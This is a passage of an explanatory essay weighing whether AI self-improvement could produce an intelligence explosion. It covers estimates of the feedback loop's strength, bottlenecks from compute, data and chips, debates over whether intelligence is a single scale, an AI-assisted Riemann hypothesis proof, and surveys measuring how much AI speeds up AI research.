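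Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find none of the evidence for them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason is that ideas may run out. Researchers have often noticed that an AI system working alone to optimise an algorithm makes quick gains at first and then hits diminishing returns, a pattern that Cunningham and the computer scientist Manish Shetty compare to apple picking.

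### Naam's lower estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion in the same month. He expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with other technologies, and eventually to improve itself without human help. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.8 times on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures.

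Most of this gap could come from one assumption, that AI has made researchers four times as productive since February 2025. If it has made them only 1.4 times as productive, Cunningham and colleagues' own formula gives a loop seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of how much faster engineers think they work, whereas Naam puts more weight on records of what the research produces. He cites OpenAI, where the number of tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling AI activity yields about 7 per cent more experiments.

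However, the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research. Experiments use a lot of computing power, so a company may be unable to run many more of them even if its AI systems write much more. Researchers could also have used the extra tokens to design better experiments or to do work that the count leaves out. The count may therefore understate how useful AI is, though the survey probably overstates it.

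Naam also compared benchmarks with real research. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take a person three hours. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, its models reached the same success rate only for work that takes a person about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. But if benchmarks overstate how useful models are in research, that usefulness would improve less than rising ECI scores suggest.

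The other disagreement is about how much extra AI researchers would contribute. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In his follow-up post, Naam argues that experiments with large teams of AI agents show much weaker returns on hard problems. In the best evidence he could find, each tenfold increase in the number of agents produced at most the same small improvement, and sometimes less. With returns like these, adding researchers can't sustain the loop if each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

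This evidence is strongest for many agents working on the same hard problem. A company that develops AI has many separate problems to solve, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of workers. The returns from adding workers in a real laboratory probably depend on how much of the research divides into separate jobs. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and he expects to revise his estimates.

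Noah Smith, who published both posts on his blog Noahpinion, found the argument strong but remained undecided because it rests on many assumptions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's recent success in mathematics. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research is similar work, in which a persistent researcher who can connect ideas from neighbouring fields finds many easy improvements that others have missed. He adds that developers can train models to do AI research because people can check the results, and he calculates that one automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human.

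This is a reason to think that human researchers have missed many easy improvements. It doesn't show how many, or how quickly machines would find them. The calculation of fifty times as much work also measures research effort, whereas Naam's objection is that results have grown much more slowly than effort.

Naam had also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR has since estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. But *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics of the study who object that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. An acceleration that depends on ever larger budgets is not self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

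## What the loop has to wait for

Even if improvements stay easy to find, a cycle of self-improvement takes as long as all its steps together, including any that machines can't speed up. The fourth premise of the singularity hypothesis is that no step has to wait for people or for slow physical processes.

Suppose a company needs 100 days to produce a better model, and AI learns to do 90 days of that work instantly. The remaining work still takes 10 days, so the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Getting close to that limit requires speeding up the 90 days of work by much more than tenfold. If that work goes ten times faster, the whole process takes 19 days, a little over five times faster. If it goes a hundred times faster, the process takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster.

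Thorstad, who takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, concludes that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that a bottleneck limits its speed. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Machines could also raise the limit later by shortening the last tenth of the work. Cutting those 10 days to 5 would raise it from tenfold to twentyfold.

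One critic complains that Thorstad names no specific bottleneck that would stop the loop. That is fair for software, where he suggests only that methods such as search may already be close to the best possible. But he does name hardware bottlenecks, including mines, factories and power supplies. The argument depends on which steps are hard to speed up, and for how long.

### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can be hard to notice at first because progress may speed up before it stalls. Cunningham and colleagues expect this when a system depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them.

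The invented example below has two algorithms, one of which AI can't improve. That one uses 10 units of computing power. The other starts at 90 units, and AI halves the amount it uses in every round. Each round takes 30 per cent less time than the one before.

| Round | Length in months | Cost of the improving algorithm | Total cost | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 | 55 | 5.1% |
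| 2 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 7.8% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 3.4% |

An observer would see progress accelerate for the first two and a half years. Progress then fades, even though the AI is improving its algorithm faster than ever, because that algorithm now accounts for very little of the total cost. The example is optimistic about AI progress, since the rounds would probably stop getting shorter once the whole system stopped improving.

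Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as redesigning the model's architecture. A stalled spurt can start again if AI learns to improve the other algorithm too.

### Human judgement

Software development shows what can happen when AI speeds up one stage of a job and people still do the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table gives their combined effect.

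| Measure of output | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They also found that the number of new apps in four large app stores had risen, but total use of new apps had not. Either the extra apps were poor or users had yet to discover them.

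The figure for releases may understate what the newest tools can do. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article from MIT's business school. Demirer told Eastwood that the results reflect ways of working that predate AI, and suggested smaller teams and more staff for the final stages. The study also covers mainly public projects. An AI company that improves its own training code doesn't have to find customers for it. Still, the results are a good reason not to measure the strength of a self-improvement loop by how much code AI writes.

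People still do some of the work in AI research, including choosing which experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, treats research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and distinguishes two ways better AI could help. More efficient AI does more of the tasks that AI can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks that used to need a person. In the 100-day example, efficiency brings the process closer to its limit, and capability raises the limit. If each generation of AI halved the share of work that needs people, from a tenth to a twentieth to a fortieth, the limit would rise from ten to twenty to forty times.

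Some evidence suggests that this share is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) tests the same skill with limited computing. One AI system chooses and interprets the experiments, another writes the code, and together they have 40 hours on a single chip to get the best score they can.

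### Computing power for experiments

Good judgement reduces the number of experiments researchers need, but probably not to zero. Nobody can reliably tell whether a new training method will work without testing it, and testing takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments.

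If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no extra chips, the gain in research speed would depend on how easily researchers can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s, which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If s is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

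In a standard economic model that gives the two inputs equal weight, unlimited researchers can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2<sup>s/(1 − s)</sup>, where s is the elasticity of substitution between the inputs and is less than 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 to 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
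| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated s at 0.25 for AI output and human effort in software, and one estimate for labour and machinery in US manufacturing is 0.7. When s is close to 1, a small error in measuring it makes a large difference to the limit. An estimate of 0.87, give or take 0.04, would allow a limit anywhere from about 30 times to about 1,000 times.

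Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses estimates from the wider economy, which imply that AI software could progress at most 2 to 100 times faster than today. Davidson thinks a limit below ten is implausible because unlimited expert researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make all the code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent savings. He adds that the estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and that they measure the effect of adding workers but not of making workers cleverer.

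Davidson's most important argument is that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against the idea that such experiments strictly limit progress, though it doesn't show that researchers could manage with very few.

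Davidson concludes that computing power probably won't hold back the early stages of a software explosion but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone brings at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation within a year, and calls these numbers very tentative.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s in the AI industry itself. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If either could replace the other, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and analysed them in two ways:

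- When they counted all research computing power alike, s came out at 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages double relative to the price of computing uses six times as much computing power per employee.
- When they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, s came out at −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of these experiments also grows.

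If s is above 1, a software explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough. Whitfill and Wu show that if s is below 1 and the supply of the scarce input is fixed, an explosion could happen only if past progress made new progress so much easier that human researchers alone could cause one. They find this fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu don't know which analysis is right, and both rest on poor data. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong because this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. The high estimate is uncertain too, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they priced computing power differently.

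In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) later considered the borderline case in which s is exactly 1. They estimated that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would increase research effort by only 26 per cent. This correction cuts the return to research to a third, which puts all their estimates below the threshold of 1. It would also reduce Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.4. But the correction assumes a fixed amount of experimentation, so it disappears if better algorithms proportionately reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

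*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) points to poorly designed experiments as a different limit on current AI agents. In a small test that repeated eight research tasks with much faster chips, the agent's papers did not improve, and their average score from an automated reviewer slipped from 4.51 to 4.26. Computing power may become the limit only after agents get better at using it.

The question is still open. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive. They think the best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Replacing some of the staff with AI agents could make the test cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

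### Data

A model also needs data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress can happen only once, such as filtering poor text out of a training set. If Millidge is right, a company that automated the invention of algorithms would have automated the smaller part of the work. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, which would make data less of a constraint.

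AI can produce some of the data itself. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt many problems and learn from the ones a computer marks correct. AI systems could also help design new training exercises, which Cunningham and colleagues say developers are only beginning to do well. Generating data is much harder when the answer has to come from outside the computer. More computing power won't reveal this year how patients fare five years after taking a new drug. A loop could therefore run quickly in programming and still wait for data in medicine.

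### Chips, energy and physical limits

Chips and power stations are the slowest inputs to expand. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and equipment, and generate a lot of energy. He accepts that machines might speed up this work, but not that they could make all of it thousands of times more efficient overnight. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips harder to cool.

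Local opposition can also stop data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

An essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues that an AI could improve itself only up to a ceiling, because it could rewrite its software but could not change its hardware without help from people or very capable robots. This is true of an AI that works alone, but companies already build new hardware for AI because they expect to profit from it. As long as people want to help, the need for them slows the loop but does not stop it.

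Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and went on to study the brain, has made the more basic objection that computers can only become so big and so fast. Self-improving machines would only reach the same limits a bit sooner, he argues, so there would be no singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical, but according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) his reason was the complexity of the human brain.

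Hawkins is right that physical limits exist, and they rule out infinite growth. But a limit prevents an intelligence explosion only if it lies close to the human level, and Hawkins gives no reason to think it does. Arriving "a bit sooner" could also matter a great deal if it meant machines making a century of progress in a few years.

### An explosion on existing hardware

Shortages of new chips matter less if the world already has enough of them. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the popular argument that cheap, powerful computers would soon lead to human-level AI. Critics usually replied that having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg pointed out that if the critics are right, a later explosion would be more sudden.

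In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argues that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on whether hardware or software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. If it is hardware, researchers will build the first such AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. They will have no computing power to spare for extra copies, so at first the explosion can go no faster than hardware improves. If it is software, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing idea. If they find it ten years after the hardware became good enough, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years in the meantime, they could immediately run 32 copies for what one would have cost ten years earlier. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang, and warns that it would leave little time to make the machines safe.

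Current AI doesn't fit neatly into either case. Training the largest models takes about as much computing power as companies can afford, but running one copy takes only a tiny fraction of that, so a company that has trained a model can immediately run many copies of it as AI researchers on the same chips. But these researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and a chip that is running a copy can't be used for an experiment. An overhang therefore does more to relieve the shortage of researchers than the shortage of computing power.

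### Revenue that buys more chips

Even if the loop needs more chips, better AI can help to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues, using a method developed by Davidson and others, add the economic loops to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. As before, p stands for the effect of past progress on new progress, q for that of AI capabilities on new progress, and r for that of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities. If p is below 1, progress accelerates when three contributions add up to more than 1:

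- Better algorithms contribute q × r / (1 − p).
- Spending on training contributes y × t, where y is the effect of capabilities on income and t is the combined effect of training computation and data on capabilities.
- Spending on computing power for research contributes r × y × e / (1 − p), where e is the effect of that computing power on new progress.

In the earlier example of a fading loop, p was 0.4, q was 0.5 and r was 0.6, so better algorithms contribute 0.5, half of what the loop needs. If y is 0.5, t is 0.6 and e is 0.5, spending on training adds 0.3 and spending on research adds 0.25. The total is then 1.05, so the loop accelerates instead of fading.

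These values are invented, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. The formula also shows only whether growth accelerates, not how soon. A round of this loop could take years if chip makers have to build new factories.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with some growing faster, but investors still fund most of their spending. The companies can therefore buy chips before they have earned the money, as long as investors expect the models to pay off. Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster, and there is little sign of that so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the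 next three.

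## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Most of those executives saw no effect from AI in years when AI systems' benchmark scores rose steeply. This is much easier to explain if the systems improved a lot at some things and only a little at others than if they simply became more intelligent. All five premises of the singularity hypothesis assume that intelligence lies on a single scale and that moving up it keeps bringing benefits.

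### The objection that there is no such scale

The AI researcher François Chollet disputed this assumption in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He held that all intelligence is specialised. An octopus's brain is suited to an octopus's life, he argued, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that people owe most of their problem-solving ability to civilisation, with its books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would add little. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

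Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in the same year that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter revived the objection in July 2026, days after Altman declared that we are in the singularity. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they deny that humans and machines are progressing along a single scale. They point out that AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do.

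Chollet supported his view with the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, if all sequences of heads and tails are equally likely, nobody can predict the next toss correctly more than half the time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that Chollet had drawn conclusions about AI from it.

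Yudkowsky argued that some methods of prediction work in far more situations than others because the real world is full of patterns. He compared three ways of predicting coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one bent coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. Within a couple of hundred tosses, the rule does nearly as well as the first program on the coin that suits that program, and it can learn any other bent coin too. But if the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule settles at one-third for heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every toss.

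This answers the objection from the theorem, but it doesn't show that all minds can be ranked by intelligence. In the coin example, each method can do nearly everything the previous one can, whereas a language model and a child can each do things the other can't. Riemer and Peter are right that in such cases the question of which is more intelligent has no good answer.

Chollet also doubted that moving up the scale of intelligence brings greater achievement or power. If it did, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve major outstanding problems and gain exceptional power, and in practice they don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, so differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. He argued that the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was no reason to expect that humans couldn't. His other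 example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself.

Chollet has since changed part of his position. In 2017 he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge and amount of practice. Thorstad mentions this as one possible definition. More recently, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Chollet has contrasted memorised skills with true general intelligence, the ability to tackle unfamiliar problems. He now treats generality as something a machine can have, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. It is less clear whether he has changed his mind about an intelligence explosion, since his case against one also relied on bottlenecks and the role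 of civilisation.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers's version of Good's argument without a general scale of intelligence rests on three assumptions:

- There is some capacity, G, such that having more of it brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G.
- People can create a system that has more G than they have.
- Large enough gains in G always bring some gain in another capacity, H, that people care about.

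If all three hold and nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop, G will explode and H will rise with it. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is "more intelligent" than a child.

The first assumption is the proportionality thesis applied to one ability, so this version is no easier to defend against diminishing returns. It also raises the new question of how far increases in G bring increases in H. Chalmers thought the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He warned that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines, but added that they need to go together in only one type of system, provided that designers can keep building systems of that type. The machine with G also doesn't need much H itself if it can build another machine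 that has it. For example, a program with no diplomatic ability might still design one that is good at diplomacy.

In his later reply to critics, Chalmers also answered the objection that intelligence depends on a body and a culture. If it does, he wrote, designers can give an AI both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that people's human point of view will distort any measure of intelligence they devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

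### Exponential computing power and linear gains

Thorstad grants that there is a single scale of intelligence but denies that machines have been moving up it exponentially. His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which collected records from several fields and calculated the average gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

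| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |

Elo points rate players of chess and similar games. In every row, each tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same gain as the last, so steady progress requires computing power to grow exponentially. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

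But the straight line in chess depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10<sup>d/400</sup> to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies a player's odds against any given opponent by about four. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the same game results give a straight line when plotted as ratings and an exponential curve when plotted as odds.

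Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially, and said that nobody had. The odds of winning at chess are one candidate, but the length of the tasks an AI system can complete is a better one because it covers more than a game. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times as much training computation adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to a doubling of task length, so 15 points correspond to tasks about eight times as long. On this rough calculation, the same progress looks linear on the index and exponential when measured by task length.

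Chalmers conceded in 2010 that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He asked only that the measure match our ordinary idea of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting.

Thompson and colleagues' result therefore can't settle whether intelligence has grown exponentially, but it is still good evidence of how much computing power improvements require. However intelligence is measured, making a three-day weather forecast a third of a degree more accurate has required ten times the computing power. Some of the trend lines must also flatten eventually. The protein score, for instance, can rise by 6.7 points only about fifteen times.

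The study is weaker evidence about self-improvement, in which machines find better designs instead of just using more computing power. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the variation in chess performance to computing power. Yet they cite research showing that a modern chess program running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 could play at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, which beat him later in the 1990s, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Algorithms and hardware improved over the same decades, so the 88 per cent probably includes some of the effect of better algorithms.

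### Problems that grow too fast

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra ability hardly seems to help. One example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities can be visited in about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> different orders. If a computer solves the problem by trying every order, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only two more cities in the same time.

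In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarizes the objection critics base on such cases. They argue that most important problems are of this kind, so even the best machine can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, gains little by doing so, and has little long-term effect on the world.

Naam applied similar reasoning to the design of AI itself in two older blog posts that Gwern quotes. Suppose people, at level 1, can build a machine at level 2, and the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its level. The new machine can do twice as much design work as people in the same time, which is enough to build a machine at level 2.83. The next two machines reach levels 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones approach level 4 but never pass it.

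That ceiling exists only because each generation gets the same amount of time and computing power. If the machines can take longer, they pass level 4, though each doubling takes about twice as long as the last. If they can also obtain more computers, they can progress faster. Gwern makes this point about resources and notes that humanity has used its intelligence to gain control of a great deal of energy and computing power.

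Gwern also questions the other steps. Proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people can often accept a good approximation. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Small advantages can add up over many decisions, and many copies of a machine can use them at once. Chess and Go are hard in the same technical sense, but machines have beaten the best human players at both.

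Some of the supposed barriers are unproven. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were unproven assumptions until an AI model found an algorithm that refuted them, though the gain in speed was tiny.

Gwern's replies refute the claim that complexity must keep AI weak, because that argument fails if any one of its steps fails. But they don't show that designing a better AI will stay easy. Naam's square law is a guess about how fast the difficulty rises, and complexity theory can't confirm or replace it. Estimates of the return to AI research are uncertain, but they are more useful here because they measure the design problem itself.

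### Narrow and broad capabilities

If intelligence consists of many abilities, the self-improvement loop may not raise all of them. It needs only the abilities that help to improve AI algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, and not the broad ones that raise output in the wider economy.

Under one proposed condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the effect of past progress plus the strength of the feedback loop through AI capabilities must exceed 1. This total counts only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the total must still exceed 1 after adding another term, z, which is the percentage change in the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. This term is negative if better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work.

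Suppose the loop's total is 1.3 and z is −0.5. Algorithms then improve at an accelerating rate, but the sum for broad capabilities is only 0.8, so their growth rate falls. People inside an AI company could see an intelligence explosion while most other businesses saw progress slow.

This second condition, unlike the first, depends on how one measures capabilities, because a logarithmic scale can make steady growth look like a slowdown. As a practical solution, Cunningham and colleagues suggest defining broad capabilities by their economic value. On the index they use for their own estimates, z appears to be close to zero. But the index is built from benchmarks, which mostly test work that is easy to mark, so it may not show the slowdown they have in mind.

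They expect acceleration to come first in tasks whose answers a computer can check, including software, games and much of mathematics. Breakthroughs there could coincide with slow progress in fields where answers are harder to check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months after Cunningham and colleagues published that prediction, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes below any given number stays very close to the value given by a known formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

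The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need about sixteen years to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed within the week. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed both versions. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers had needed nearly a month to check Claude's attack on AES.

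The result is a strong reply to Chollet's argument from human limits. Many of the most gifted mathematicians of the past 167 years had failed to prove the hypothesis, but their failure was a poor guide to what a machine could help do. The result is better evidence than AlphaGo Zero's success, because mathematics is much less confined than a board game. It also counts against the complexity objection, since proving theorems is a task that is supposed to be too hard in general.

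The proof's implications for work that no computer can check are less clear, because a success with a checker doesn't show how well the model would have done without one. Suppose a model gets 99 of every 100 steps right. If nobody checks its work, an argument of 1,000 steps will almost certainly contain a mistake. If a computer checks every step, the model can redo the ones that fail and complete a correct argument with only about ten extra attempts.

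Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't help decide which approach to try. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. This fits the idea that people still contribute most where a computer can't check the work, but one project is weak evidence, and Claude may need less guidance next time.

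Only some of the work in AI research can be measured. An evaluator can time a training routine, but no comparable test shows which abilities a model should have or whether a promising idea deserves another year. The self-improvement loop might therefore move quickly through the measurable work but be held up by the parts that need judgement. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress could suddenly become broad. A system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use.

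Uneven progress is dangerous because models could become much better at designing their successors before people become any better at judging whether those successors are safe. No proof checker can certify that a new model has the aims its makers intended.

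## How much of AI development AI now does

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and since 2025 researchers have tried to measure how much difference this makes. They have timed programmers, surveyed staff, counted code and completed tasks, and tracked how fast the models themselves improve. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because the tools changed so quickly and partly because speeding up programmers doesn't necessarily speed up the company as a whole.

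### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but after the trial they estimated that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

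Random assignment is a major strength of the trial, because people otherwise save AI for the tasks that suit it. But the trial had only sixteen developers, they knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and their tools predate agents that can work alone for hours. METR's later evidence points to a speed-up. For example, technical workers it surveyed put the gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. The 19 per cent figure is now out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the newer evidence consists of similar self-estimates.

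### What staff say about their own work

The highest estimates come from Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

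OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their team would give up for three months to keep its advanced coding agents, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's people or 30 per cent of its computing power. A team of ten that accepts the first trade believes six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, so the agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much less than twelve, and less than half the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

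The question was hypothetical, and a team that suddenly lost its agents would also lose time readjusting to working without them. Staff said they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, as one would expect if computing power is the scarcer input.

### Counting code

Favaro and Clark (2026) give Anthropic's own figures for how much of its code Claude writes. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year earlier, the company's engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20 per cent of their work, according to a survey of 132 of them reported in Shibu's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025). The two percentages measure different things, because an engineer who plans a change, has Claude write it and then corrects it adds to Claude's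 share of the code without handing over the whole task.

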